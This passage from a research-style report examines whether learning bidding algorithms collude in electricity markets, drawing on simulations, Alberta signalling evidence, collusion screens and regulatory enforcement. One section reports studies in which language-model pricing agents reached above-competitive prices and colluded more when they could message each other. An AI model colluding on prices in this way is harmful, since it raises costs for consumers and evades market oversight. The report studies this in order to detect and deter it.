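| Generators' costs per megawatt-hour | All €20, from €10 to €30, or from €1 to €40 |

This gave 18 environments, each with fixed demand, costs and line limits. Without line limits, any three generators could have met even the highest demand, so no single generator was indispensable.

Each program chose one number, a slope between 0 and 4,000, which determined its offers:

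offer = true cost + slope × share of capacity.

For example, a generator with a cost of €20 and a slope of 40 asks about €40 for output in the middle of its range. After each round, each program received its own output and profit and the price at every connection point, but not its rivals' offers.

The programs trained for 100,000 market rounds in each environment, with a discount factor of 0.99. They bid at random for the first 4,000 rounds, and their random experiments faded out over the first 90,000. The results cover the last 10,000 rounds.

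Prices were generally only modestly above the competitive benchmark without transmission line limits, and much higher with them. They were highest when demand was high and costs were similar. Bidders' market power behind full lines could produce this pattern without collusion.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then chose three environments for closer study, all with line limits. They looked for stable bids that were not simply at the upper limit and that left at least one generator an immediate gain from changing its offer. They ran three tests:

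- **Forced deviation.** The researchers took over one generator and made it bid for the highest immediate profit, given its rivals' latest offers. Collusion should lead the rivals to lower their bids for a while, hurting the deviating generator, and then return to their old bids.
- **Short sight.** They retrained the programs with a very low discount factor and very little memory. If collusion had kept prices high, bids should fall.
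- **Repeated best responses.** Starting from the learned bids, the generators took turns choosing the most profitable immediate offer. Under collusion, the first to change should gain at first and end up worse off.

| | Low demand, costs €1–40 | Low demand, costs €10–30 | Medium demand, costs €1–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced deviation | All three rivals lowered their bids, then moved back | Two rivals responded strongly, one hardly at all | No clear punishment |
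| Short sight | No general fall in bids, but punishment disappeared | No general fall in bids, but punishment disappeared | Bids stayed close to their earlier level |
| Repeated best responses | Early gains, then generally lower profits | Early gains, then lower profits for all | No such pattern |
| Researchers' conclusion | Consistent with tacit collusion | Consistent with tacit collusion | Market power from line limits |

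The researchers suggest that in the middle case, one generator could leave the punishment to the other two because their response was enough. They describe the study as an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence.

### How strong the evidence is

The most awkward result came from the short-sight test, where Seredyński and Tsaousoglou had predicted lower bids but bids did not generally fall. They still counted the test as support for collusion in the two low-demand cases, because the generators stopped punishing a forced deviation. But programs with almost no memory can hardly punish anyone, whatever made their bids high. The level of the bids is more informative, because if generators bid about as high without punishment as with it, punishment may account for little of the high price. The researchers acknowledge that market power from the line limits also supports prices in the two low-demand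 cases.

A test based on repeated best responses can't distinguish collusion from a failure to learn. Suppose the two plants in the 90-megawatt example both offer €100 only because neither has tried a lower price. The first to offer €99 gains €3,510. Its rival then undercuts it, and the price falls step by step until both earn less than before. The plants would pass the test even if their learned strategies contained no punishment, because they stop using those strategies once they start taking turns to best-respond.

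The forced deviation is therefore the strongest evidence for collusion, but it is not conclusive, because a generator may lower its bid after a rival does simply to keep selling. Calvano and colleagues could answer this objection because both sellers went below the forced price, but Seredyński and Tsaousoglou report nothing similar.

In the market-power case, when the researchers took over one generator and changed its bid, it earned more and kept the gain because its rivals did not retaliate. Its program had missed a more profitable bid. Line limits may explain most of the high price, but incomplete learning probably contributed.

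The generators also did not learn independently, because during training the part of each program that estimated the value of a bid could use information about the whole market. The researchers allowed this to make learning more stable. After training, each program bid using only its own information. Competing firms would not normally train their software this way, so the study doesn't show that programs developed separately would reach the same result.

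Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose their three cases because they looked suspicious and did not apply the three tests to the other 15 environments, so two out of three is not an estimate of how common collusion would be. Their paper also mentions no repeated training with different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's early experiments. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions per setting and found considerable variation between them. If each environment was trained only once, a punishment pattern could be an accident of that run. Repeating each of the three cases 20 times would be an easy way to check.

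Constant demand is another simplification, since the programs don't have to adapt to changes in demand, but collusion can persist when demand varies. When Calvano and colleagues made demand vary at random, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learning sellers with a low discount factor behaved as collusion theory predicts, lowering their prices in booms, when undercutting a rival is most profitable, and raising them in downturns.

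### The dispute over failed learning

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined the claims of Calvano and colleagues by reducing their market to two prices. The low price is the one-shot equilibrium and the high price is the monopoly price. A seller's profits per round, multiplied by 100 and rounded, are:

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
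|---|---|---|
| Seller charges the high price | 34 | 12 |
| Seller charges the low price | 37 | 22 |

One collusive strategy is to charge the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the last round, and the low price otherwise. When both sellers use it, a price cut by one leads to one round of low prices and then a return to high ones. The seller that cut its price earns 37 in the round of the cut and 22 in the next, a total of 59, instead of the 68 it would have earned by keeping its price high. Werner found that the most successful programs in his experiments used this strategy.

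In 1,000 simulations, about 43 percent of pairs ended in an equilibrium with punishment, but both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time. Many of the high prices therefore came from pairs of strategies in which at least one seller could have done better by changing strategy.

Den Boer and colleagues also showed how a forced price cut can give a misleading result. Suppose seller B responds to price cuts by seller A, but A never responds to cuts by B and keeps its own price low for one more round after cutting it. If researchers force A to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one, which looks like punishment. But because A never responds, B could undercut it in every round and earn 37 instead of 34, so B has failed to learn its best strategy. Forcing B to cut its price as well would reveal this. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou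 forced only one generator to deviate in each of their cases.

Even programs with no memory can reach high prices by mistake. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, attribute this to programs reducing their exploration too quickly. Suppose both sellers each earn 22 at the low price, and both happen to try the high price in the same round. Each earns 34, so the high price now looks better to both programs. If only one had tried it, that program would have earned 12 and gone back to the low price. Undercutting the other seller would earn 37, but a program that has almost stopped exploring may not discover this. In a market simulation by Abada and colleagues, Q-learning programs cooperated less when they explored more thoroughly.

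If simultaneous experiments cause the problem, staggering them should remove it. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports that memoryless programs reached roughly competitive prices when they never updated at the same time. A day-ahead electricity auction is closer to simultaneous updating, because all sellers submit offers by one deadline and receive the results together. Firms that retrained their software on different days would be less likely to experiment at the same time.

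The range of permitted prices can also make poor learning look like collusion. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that two sellers choosing at random from the 15 prices used by Calvano and colleagues would earn about 26 percent more than in the one-shot equilibrium. If the list were centred on the equilibrium price, they would earn 22 percent less than in equilibrium. In the simulation with the seven-point grid, generators could never offer below cost, and a slope chosen at random would average 2,000. At that slope, a generator offers output in the middle of its range at about €1,000 above cost, so a program that had learned very little could still bid extremely high.

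Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (*Algorithmic collusion*, 2023) responded to related criticism by testing their programs where collusion was impossible. Two sellers offered the same product, which cost 1 to make and for which buyers would pay up to 2. The programs had no memory. Those that explored at random settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Those that started with exaggerated estimates of what every price would earn, and explored only as those estimates fell, got stuck at much higher prices. When the programs that explored at random were given memory and a high discount factor, they earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profits and punished forced price cuts.

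The same kind of program competed when it could not collude, which is good evidence against the claim that poor exploration explains everything. But this does not explain why the programs in Calvano and colleagues' study also punish a rival for raising its price, which they acknowledge and find puzzling.

### Whether firms would wait for collusion

In the main experiments by Calvano and colleagues, the programs took between about 400,000 and several million rounds to settle on stable strategies. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that, with a discount factor of 0.95, all rounds after the first 165 together contribute less than 0.1 percent of a firm's discounted profit. A firm that discounts at this rate would therefore gain almost nothing from collusion that emerges so late.

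The wait is shorter in electricity markets that clear often. With a round every five minutes, 100,000 rounds take less than a year and 850,000 take about eight years, compared with 97 years for 850,000 rounds in an hourly market. A firm trading every five minutes would also have a discount factor much closer to 1 than 0.95 is. But in the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues found that collusive equilibria became rarer as the discount factor approached 1, even when the programs explored for longer.

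Firms could avoid the wait by training their software in a simulator first. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes exploration as a "costless pre-game" when researchers judge programs only by their final behaviour. Simulator training also costs a firm little, but in the live market the program faces rivals that behave differently from those it trained with. Den Boer and colleagues cite a study by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn in which collusion broke down when programs moved from training to the market.

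*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026), the version of the paper published in Management Science in June, adds the objection that the simulated competitors all use the same algorithm, settings and price lists, and all start at the same moment. Den Boer and colleagues argue that firms might need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange this, particularly as Q-learning earned less than the first alternative they tried. They conclude that autonomous collusion has not yet been shown to be a practical threat. The objection also applies to Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's four generators, which all used the same algorithm and settings.

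Studies of more advanced algorithms have not settled the dispute. Abada and colleagues found that apparent collusion disappeared when they replaced Q-learning with actor-critic programs, in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates their value. These programs also consistently earned more than Q-learning, so a firm would have little reason to choose the simpler method. Abada and colleagues suggest that choosing an overly simple algorithm might be a sign of tacit collusion. But Calvano and colleagues cite work by Frick in which actor-critic programs learned to collude much faster than Q-learning. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou also used an actor-critic method. The results probably depend on the market and the training settings as much as on how advanced the algorithm is.

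The Italian market model of Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues shows how much training settings can affect outcomes. Its programs represent companies deciding which power plants to build, so the study concerns investment more than daily bidding. Each program learned independently, and the researchers searched extensively for training settings that produced competitive outcomes. They describe an earlier bidding study in which independent programs reached a competitive equilibrium after a similar search.

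This search suited their purpose of comparing market designs without errors from poor learning. It also means that the competitive outcomes are not evidence that learning programs tend to compete. A generating company would choose its settings for profit, and it might keep settings that led to high prices and high profits without knowing whether its program had learned to collude.

### Sellers that are language models

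A language model can set prices without long trial and error in the market, which weakens the objection about slow learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on these models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without outside direction. Seemingly innocuous phrases in the instructions substantially affected prices. The researchers traced part of the behaviour to concerns about price wars that appeared in the models' reasoning, and found similar results in auctions.

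*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put five buyers and five sellers, all language models, in a simulated metals market for 30 rounds. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other, which is closer to an explicit agreement than to tacit collusion. Pressure to make more profit led them to collude sooner and at higher levels. Mixing different models in a group did not always reduce collusion, so differences between firms' software may offer less protection than den Boer and colleagues' argument implies.

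Neither study simulated an electricity market. An electricity bidder would face transmission line limits, hourly changes in demand and, for a battery, limits on stored energy. Its training data might also include accounts of past manipulation cases, which a Q-learning program's would not.

### Batteries and attempts to lower prices

Storage owners can raise prices by holding back energy when it is scarce. In *Storage games*, a theoretical study without learning agents, Roger (2025) found that head-on competition between storage operators is not always an equilibrium when their market power is large. Showing that batteries in a simulation earn more than they would under perfect competition is therefore not enough to establish tacit collusion.

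In *Algorithms in Power Markets*, Abada and Lambin simulated a few companies that each managed batteries for many households. Q-learning programs controlled the charging to maximise the benefit to their own households, using only past prices and results. The programs quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. In the published study, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Abada and Lambin called these outcomes "seemingly collusive" and concluded that imperfect exploration could be the cause.

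Abada and Lambin first tried adding a player, which could represent a regulator, that aimed to maximise the total benefit to society. It had no significant effect. *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets* (Zhang, 2023) tested a similar player in their model and in a simpler one, and it failed in both.

Two other measures worked better for Abada and Lambin. One was to give each small battery owner a separate program, instead of letting a few companies control whole fleets. This increases the number of independent sellers, so economic theory predicts the improvement. Experiments by Calvano and colleagues suggest how large it could be. In their market for consumer goods, two sellers kept 85 percent of the possible profit gain from collusion, three kept 64 percent and four kept 56 percent.

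The other measure was to let a party such as the grid operator take part while the programs were still learning, to steer them away from collusion. Abada and Lambin describe the effect as substantial, but their conference abstract gives no price figures. The measure would be hard to apply if firms trained their software privately, because the operator could not take part. Firms might also retrain their software later under different conditions.

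Zhang found that limits on battery size and output did not improve results enough, while a suitable tax or a scheme of rewards and penalties did. The design of the tax matters because an 80 percent tax on all profits, for example, would leave every choice in the same order of profitability, so the programs would have no new reason to lower their offers. In the two-plant example, it would reduce profits of €3,600 to €720 and €7,110 to €1,422. A tax that rose with the price could change the order, but the regulator would need a good estimate of the competitive price to set it.

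The comparison between Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's grids suggests that relieving bottlenecks could lower prices considerably, though they did not test any remedies. In the simulation of California's market by Yu, Liu and Price, a cap on offers behind bottlenecks removed about four-fifths of the extra cost to buyers. The operator can apply such a cap without first finding out whether high offers come from collusion, market power or poor learning. The cap would do less where sellers colluded without a bottleneck, because it would not apply to their offers.

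## Evidence from live markets on coordinated and automated bidding

Researchers studying live markets cannot force price cuts as they can in simulations, so they have to work with the bids that companies chose to make. Some of the most detailed evidence of possible coordination comes from Alberta, Canada, where the grid operator published every offer within minutes. The market was an ordinary energy auction dominated by large companies with coal and gas plants, and none of the researchers attributed the bids to a learning algorithm.

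### Price patterns in Alberta

In 2013 five companies controlled about 65 percent of Alberta's generating capacity. They could offer each plant's output in up to seven blocks, at prices from zero to C$999.99 per megawatt-hour, and the most expensive block in use set the price for everyone. A company could lawfully use its own market power to raise that price, because plants had to recover their fixed costs from the market.

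About ten minutes after each hour, the operator released the Historical Trading Report, which listed every offer for that hour without the companies' names. The names followed 60 days later. Companies could change their prices until two hours before delivery. Offers for the hour starting at 5 a.m. therefore appeared at about 6:10, and rivals could first respond to them in their offers for the hour starting at 9 a.m., a lag of four hours.

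The consultancy CRA (2011) warned Alberta's market monitor that this report could increase the risk of coordination. In August 2013 the monitor alleged that large companies were "tagging" their offers with recognisable patterns so that rivals would know who was asking a high price and could safely raise their own.

Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, looked for such patterns in offers above C$100, more than any plant's running cost. From May 2010, TransCanada's prices followed a seven-day cycle. On the first day of the month they ended in 6, 15, 24 cents and so on, in steps of nine. On the second day they ended in 7, 16, 25 cents and so on, and the cycle restarted on the eighth day. Between January 2011 and June 2013, 86.5 percent of the company's high offers fitted the cycle. A rival that attributed every matching offer to TransCanada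 would have been right 82 to 87 percent of the time.

In about a tenth of hours, Capital Power used a different pattern, a run of at least four offers exactly C$1 apart. On 19 February 2013, for example, it repriced output from two coal units, which it had mostly offered below C$30, in steps from C$936 to C$942. A rival could then raise its own price from C$200 to C$900 and still sell before Capital Power. This pattern was harder to recognise. ATCO, another large company, would have identified Capital Power correctly about 80 percent of the time. The other large companies would have done so only about a third of the time, because ATCO's offers often looked similar to Capital Power's.

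Brown and colleagues tested whether companies used the information by identifying hours when a company's rivals suddenly changed the amount they offered above C$100 by more than 100 megawatts. Four hours later, ATCO was 2.5 percentage points more likely than its average of 12.1 percent to make a sudden change too. Capital Power was 2.2 points more likely, compared with an average of 6.2 percent. The four-hour delay suggests that these companies used the information, because it matches the publication schedule, while other public data allowed a response after three hours. TransCanada, whose price cycle was the easiest to recognise, showed no four-hour response.

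Capital Power responded most strongly to ATCO, which had no comparable price cycle. But rivals could often recognise ATCO by the size of its offers, since it made 89 percent of high-priced offers of exactly 46 megawatts. Such sizes may simply reflect a plant's equipment, so companies could recognise one another without anyone sending a signal. The price patterns may have had innocent causes too. *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown and Eckert, 2019) reports suggestions from industry participants that companies might have wanted to find their own offers quickly in the published list, or that bored employees might have invented the patterns to amuse themselves.

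### Coordination or separate market power

A company can recognise a rival without colluding with it. As with the simulated plants that both offered €100, the question is whether a company could have immediately earned more by lowering its price. Brown and Eckert tested this with data from 2013. For each hour, they estimated a company's expected profit from its actual offers, allowing for uncertainty about demand and wind. They then moved the company's expensive offers up or down in steps of C$100, kept its rivals' offers unchanged, and recalculated the profit.

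Capital Power and TransCanada could both have earned more. These are the average hourly gains they passed up in the quarter of hours with the least spare capacity:

| | Days without Capital Power's pattern | Days with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Power | C$8,091 | C$13,888 |
| TransCanada | C$15,690 | C$17,502 |

Capital Power could usually have made the gain just by lowering its high prices, and the cost of starting plants did not explain its lost profit. The difference between the two kinds of day was statistically significant for Capital Power but not, in the main analysis, for TransCanada. ATCO's offers were consistent with maximising its own profit.

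The size of these gains is weaker evidence than the difference between days. Brown and Eckert used the best of many alternative offers in each hour and counted the gain as zero if none beat the actual offers. The average therefore couldn't be negative, and errors in the estimates would tend to raise it. The comparison between days is less vulnerable to this bias, but Capital Power chose when to use its pattern and may have faced unusual conditions on those days. A company might also sacrifice profit in the hourly market to raise the price of its long-term contracts, as an earlier study of England and Wales acknowledged. ATCO's result doesn't rule out collusion, because in some theories one company holds back output and the others benefit without sacrificing profit.

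In *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas considered an explanation that doesn't require collusion. A company that sees its rivals' recent offers can better judge how far to raise its own price before it loses too many sales. Two of the researchers worked for the market monitor and had confidential records of when companies changed their offers. They removed the price changes made after the last report available before each deadline, then recalculated prices for all 52,584 hours from 2010 to 2015. Actual prices averaged C$2.48 per megawatt-hour, or about 4.2 percent, more than the recalculated prices, and the difference cost consumers roughly C$1.14 billion.

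Some of those late changes may have been responses to plant failures or other news. Brown and colleagues had also objected to similar calculations, arguing that companies would have made different first offers if they hadn't expected to revise them. The estimate is therefore an approximate cost of late repricing, and the published offers may have caused only part of that cost.

The timing suggests that at least part of the price effect came from companies exercising market power separately. TransCanada's cycle stopped in August 2013, when the monitor published its allegations, and Capital Power's pattern had largely disappeared by mid-2014. But the price effect measured by Olmstead and colleagues was still about C$2 larger in 2015 than in 2010. Companies may have recognised one another in other ways, but the two known patterns can't explain the 2015 effect.

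In May 2017 the Alberta Utilities Commission ordered the operator to stop publishing the report. A majority of the commission concluded that the report had increased market power in certain conditions and could have helped companies to signal, but found too little evidence that it had helped them coordinate in any specific instance. Olmstead and colleagues suggested repeating their analysis with data from after the change. Their published estimate covers only the period up to 2015, so it doesn't show whether, or how much, prices fell when publication stopped.

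### How collusion screens work

A collusion screen is a routine test that picks out bids or markets for closer investigation. Brown, Eckert and Silveira (2023) reviewed the available methods in *Screening for Collusion in Wholesale Electricity Markets*. Some screens test whether a market's structure makes collusion likely. Suppose demand is 9,000 megawatts, total supply is 10,000, and two companies own 900 megawatts each. The operator could meet demand if one company withheld its capacity, but not if both did, so together they could set a very high price.

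Other screens examine behaviour and may look for offers clustered at high prices above a steep step (as in Alberta), prices that vary less than they should, companies that take turns winning, or bids in one market that create demand in another. A price far above a plant's estimated cost is also a possible sign, but an ambiguous one.

A case in Italy combined several of these features in an ancillary service market. Brown and colleagues recount that three companies in the Campania region were fined in 2012 for colluding over voltage support. The companies took turns winning the auction, and were also accused of keeping plants out of the day-ahead market so that the operator would need to buy voltage support from them. Because results were published with a delay, their bids in one week were related to those from two weeks earlier, so an investigator who compared only consecutive weeks could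 have missed the connection. People ran this cartel, but the shortage they were accused of creating resembles the strategy that the program in the simulated rural grid discovered by itself.

Electricity auctions suit collusion because the same companies meet every hour or every few minutes, often in several markets, and can observe much of what their rivals do. A company that undercuts the others can expect them to respond quickly. Because the auctions are so frequent, market monitors also have thousands of bids to compare, along with data on demand, plant failures and congestion that investigators in most industries would lack.

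Screens for collusion often raise false alarms. Consumers hardly reduce their use when the price rises, and large-scale storage has historically been expensive, so the failure of one plant can multiply the price within minutes even without collusion. Plants' true costs are private, and neighbouring markets are often too different to serve as a comparison. If collusion is rare, most of the hours flagged by even an accurate screen can be false alarms. Suppose companies collude in 20 of a year's 8,760 hours, and a screen flags 16 of those hours and 2 percent of the others. It will flag about 175 hours without collusion, so only about one flagged hour in twelve will involve collusion.

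Screens can also miss real coordination. Electricity auctions often have several equilibria, and companies might use signals to settle on the most profitable one. Each company would then be maximising its own profit given its rivals' bids, so the test used on Capital Power would not detect the coordination.

In *Information and Transparency*, Brown, Cajueiro and colleagues (2023) used machine learning to find patterns that a person might overlook. They trained their software on three months of Alberta offers labelled with company names, then used it to identify the companies behind later offers, based on details such as size, price and the digits after the decimal point. Its accuracy averaged 86 percent before August 2013. Even without the software, labelling every rival's offer "other" would have been right about two-thirds of the time across the whole sample, because most offers came from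 companies outside the three under suspicion.

After the monitor's allegations, the software's accuracy at identifying companies fell below 50 percent in some cases as their prices became more random. The software later learned to tell them apart again. This is good evidence that the companies changed their bidding and that removing names does little to hide their identities, but it doesn't test whether they colluded.

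Training a program to predict collusion directly requires examples of bids from proven cartels, and electricity markets have few. Some researchers have used simulated collusion instead, but a program trained this way may recognise only the kinds of collusion in the simulation. Duso, Harrington and colleagues (2025) instead searched more than 300,000 transcripts of companies' calls with investors for language associated with collusion. An investigator could use the results to decide where to look, but the method does not examine bids.

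### How far batteries bid automatically

Australia's National Electricity Market sets a price every five minutes, which leaves people little time to revise a battery's offers by hand. According to the analytics company Modo Energy (2025), the number of energy bids rose from 5,000 a day in 2021 to 30,000 in 2025, largely because of batteries. The increase is only a rough guide to automation, because there were also many more batteries. "One market into many" (Energy-Storage.news) reports that their capacity grew from 261 megawatts to 6.1 gigawatts in five years.

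The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) has also reported a significant increase in automated bidding. In its August 2026 bulletin, *Automated bidding and utilisation of third party services*, the AER describes the software as following pre-defined rules and tells companies to maintain appropriate oversight of it. Companies remain responsible for their bids even when a contractor's software submits them.

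Fluence, which supplies bidding software, says that people still set the strategy. In its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), it told the regulator that a trader often changes a setting and an algorithm then calculates and submits the new bids. This is a supplier's account of its own industry, but it is consistent with the AER's description of software that follows rules.

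Most such software works by optimisation. It forecasts prices, calculates the most profitable schedule the battery can follow, and repeats the calculation when the forecast changes. If the forecast is A$150 at 5 p.m. and A$300 at 6 p.m., the software saves the energy for 6 p.m. The forecast may come from machine learning, but unlike a reinforcement learning program, the software doesn't try unusual bids to discover what they earn.

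Fixed optimisation software can still exercise market power. Suppose its trained forecasting model predicts a price of A$200 if it sells 100 megawatt-hours and A$260 if it sells 80. Selling 100 earns A$20,000 and selling 80 earns A$20,800, so the software will hold back 20 megawatt-hours. This takes only a forecast that includes the effect of its own sales, with no trial and error in the live market. Engineers could also write a fixed rule that punishes a rival's price cuts. In Australia, the operator publishes each unit's offers with the company's name a day later, so such a rule wouldn't depend on decoding price endings.

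The extent of automation is harder to establish elsewhere. In its account of British batteries, Ofgem doesn't specify how many of their algorithms learn. The market operators in Texas and California publish past bids, but these don't show whether a trader, an optimiser or a learning program chose them. Battery growth in those markets therefore doesn't measure the number of learning bidders.

In March 2026 the AER (2026) began consulting on greater transparency for automated bids and asked companies how they used AI. It proposed that companies disclose when automated software had made a revised bid. Fluence objected that many companies would attach the label to everything, because so many bids involve some automation. That is a reasonable objection to a single label. A more useful label would distinguish software that follows fixed rules from software that changes its strategy in response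 to profit, and would record when a company retrained the software.

### Effects on prices

None of the Australian figures isolates the effect of automated bidding on energy or frequency service prices. Energy-Storage.news' *Australia’s battery storage fleet triples daily load-shifting* reports that batteries set the energy price in 32 percent of intervals in the first quarter of 2026, and that the average price was 12 percent lower than a year earlier. The additional batteries contributed to that fall, but they would probably have done so under human traders too. Modo Energy found that revising bids more often did not help batteries capture more of the available revenue. Batteries that used the same software could also have very different results. This counts against the idea that frequent revision is profitable by itself, but it doesn't show how the revisions affected prices.

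Frequency services now bring Australian batteries little money. Energy-Storage.news puts the batteries' revenue for the quarter at A$96.9 million, of which A$93.9 million came from buying and selling energy, leaving about A$3 million for everything else. Prices for frequency services can still jump. The AER's *Electricity prices above $5,000 MWh* (2025), covering July to September, recorded 53 high prices for these services in South Australia. All involved planned network outages, which suggests that too few suppliers could reach the area. An automated bidder might have taken advantage of that shortage, but a human trader could have done the same.

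The AER's *Electricity prices above $5,000 MWh* (2025) for April to June counted 66 half-hours of very high energy prices over six days and listed the significant revised bids for each event. In an opinion piece on the news site RenewEconomy, one critic used earlier lists like these to argue that battery owners were adopting the market power "playbook" of older generators. Currently Speaking's *Bidding algorithms*, a newsletter article, argues the opposite, that batteries bring new competitors into a concentrated market. Both can be true, since a new battery may lower prices on most days and hold back energy on a few. The effect also depends on who owns the battery, because a large generator has more to gain from a high price if the rest of its fleet is selling at the same time.

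A better test would compare prices before and after companies adopted automated software. In the main example, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and used changes in pricing behaviour to infer when each had adopted a pricing algorithm. Profit margins rose at stations with nearby competitors, and in markets with two stations they rose only when both had adopted. The result applies only partly to electricity markets, because petrol stations post prices that rivals can see and match within minutes, while power companies submit sealed offers to an auction with limits on plants and transmission lines. The researchers also could not observe whether the stations' software learned.

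### The search for a live case

No public case described here shows a learning bidder colluding or gaming a payment rule in a live electricity market. The AER (2026) reported in August that it had found no sustained market power across the National Electricity Market as a whole, but that automation, battery bidding and the behaviour of companies with several plants were making conduct harder to assess. A market-wide finding could also miss brief coordination in one region or in a small frequency service market.

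Bids alone would leave the same ambiguity as in Alberta, so identifying a case would also require evidence about the software. A regulator would need to know which version was running, what reward it had been trained on, and whether a person had changed its settings. With a copy of the program, the regulator could test it with a forced price cut, as researchers do with simulated bidders.

The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules, has examined the risk of algorithmic collusion. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the commission considered it impractical to retrain algorithms to avoid collusion and nearly impossible to trace how some of them reach their conclusions. It also saw problems with restricting automated bidding, which helps companies manage complex systems and often lowers prices. RenewEconomy reports that the commission saw home batteries as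 one remedy, because they can supply energy when prices rise, which makes collusion less profitable. Abada and Lambin's simulations suggest that this remedy would work better if the batteries were not all controlled by a few companies.

The Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer advocate, wants closer monitoring without waiting for proof of harm. Its *Submission in response to the AER’s consultation paper* asked the regulator to watch for implicit collusion among AI bidders and to seek stronger powers over manipulation through revised bids. Neoen, a battery owner, was more concerned about the volume of records. Its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) argued that bids replaced before the market clears give other participants little information, because only the last bid can affect the price. That is mostly true of the price in a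 single interval, but the discarded bids could be some of the most useful evidence for an investigator trying to work out whether a program was responding to a rival.

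## How exploitation is caught and what makes it unprofitable

Market monitors usually can't tell from a bid whether a trader or a learning program chose it, but they can compare what a battery was paid with what it did. Such comparisons helped start the Californian battery cases, and they would also work when a program chose the bids. Deterrence depends on the chance of detection, the size of the penalty and, for a learning program, whether the penalty affects its training.

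### From a screen to an investigation

FERC receives about 39 gigabytes of data a day on bids, offers and results from the six grid operators whose markets it oversees. FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025) describes how analysts run automated screens on this data, then check whether market conditions could account for anything unusual. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, they ran 160 electricity screens and dashboards each month, covering more than 44,000 pricing points.

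Several of FERC's screens match tactics from past cases. Some flag abnormal payments outside the market price, which were the source of JP Morgan's profits. Others flag odd technical limits, such as the bank's 20-hour minimum run time. FERC also screens for virtual trades that lose money and for unusual behaviour by batteries.

The analysts conducted 1,920 reviews of electricity trading that year. They opened 36 inquiries, which can involve calling the company. They referred 10 of these for investigation, closed 21, and still had five open at the end of the year. About 0.5 percent of reviews led to a referral, but that isn't the chance of being caught, because many of the reviews concerned innocent trading and nobody knows how many violations the screens missed.

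One of the closed inquiries shows that a legitimate offer can look like manipulation. A gas plant had received more in make-whole payments than any other generator over a month, mostly because it offered the output of its extra burners at almost twice the cost estimate on file. FERC's staff called the company and found that the offer was close to the plant's real costs and that the company had not updated the estimate.

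FERC is replacing fixed-threshold screens with dashboards that analysts can adjust. This makes it harder for traders to stay just below a known limit, as City Power's partners hoped to do by trading in smaller blocks. A learning program could find such a limit by trial and error only if alerts affected its reward. They rarely would, because a company usually hears about an alert only if FERC opens an inquiry.

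Market monitors are the other main source of cases. They must make a referral to FERC whenever they have reason to believe a violation has occurred, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. In fiscal 2025 they made 22 referrals, of which at least 11 involved possible manipulation and at least 19 involved possible breaches of an operator's rules. Sixteen led to investigations that year, a much higher share than for FERC's own reviews. This is to be expected, since a monitor has already examined the conduct before referring it.

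CAISO's monitor referred all three of the California battery cases described earlier, but a referral doesn't stop the conduct. The monitor referred NextEra in April 2023, 15 months after the first violations, and FERC counted further violations until September.

An investigation can also expose a bad rule without finding a violation. In fiscal 2025, a monitor complained that an operator was committing plants early and basing the plants' make-whole payments on offers updated afterward. FERC found that the updates reflected real costs and closed the matter, but by then the operator had begun working to change the rule.

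### Records that reveal a missing service

A fourth Californian case shows how comparing a battery's forecast charge with its actual charge can reveal exploitation. Two companies, both called Sonoran West Solar Holdings, owned the Crimson batteries, which could store 800 and 600 megawatt-hours. Between October 2022 and February 2023, they often told CAISO that the batteries would hold plenty of energy at midnight, when in fact they were often close to empty. On those dates, according to FERC, the forecasts were too high by an average of 480 megawatt-hours for one battery and 426 for the other.

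Vista's forecasts had been too low, which won it larger regulation awards. The Crimson forecasts were too high, and they became profitable when the companies also wrongly reported, before outages on at least four dates, that a battery could hold no energy while out of service. CAISO's software therefore had to schedule the battery to sell its supposed energy before the outage, even though the owners had bid close to the $1,000 cap.

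Suppose a battery reports 480 megawatt-hours and has to be empty by morning. If the market price is $60 per megawatt-hour and it bids $1,000, the make-whole payment is 480 × $940, or $451,200. The Crimson batteries received $2,473,265 for the four dates, including almost $2.2 million for two days in January. The companies agreed to these facts but neither admitted nor denied a violation.

In each battery case, a monitor could find the mismatch by comparing records that the operator already held or could request:

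| Case | Records to compare | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | Forecast charge and existing awards | A forecast of 4 megawatt-hours or less, despite an award that would keep about 20 in the battery |
| Crimson | Forecast and measured charge at midnight | Forecasts hundreds of megawatt-hours too high |
| NextEra | Instructions and metered output every five minutes | Shortfalls when the shared connection was nearly full |
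| Terra-Gen | Control status, outage reports and prices | Departures when charging was expensive, but not when CAISO wanted power |

Some shortfalls don't appear in routine data. McGuireWoods describes a 2026 settlement over two 60.5-megawatt generating units in New York. In July 2021 their owner, MPH Rockaway, modified the second unit to run on gas. When both units ran on gas together, the second unit's compressor drew power from the first, reducing the first unit's delivered output by 2.7 megawatts. The owner had measured the first unit's capacity in 2020, when the units ran separately, and kept selling that full capacity. It admitted the violations and agreed to return $626,642 and pay a $185,000 penalty.

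Testing the first unit alone would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, a battery program could pass separate tests for energy trading and regulation but be unable to deliver both at once.

### The break-even chance of being caught

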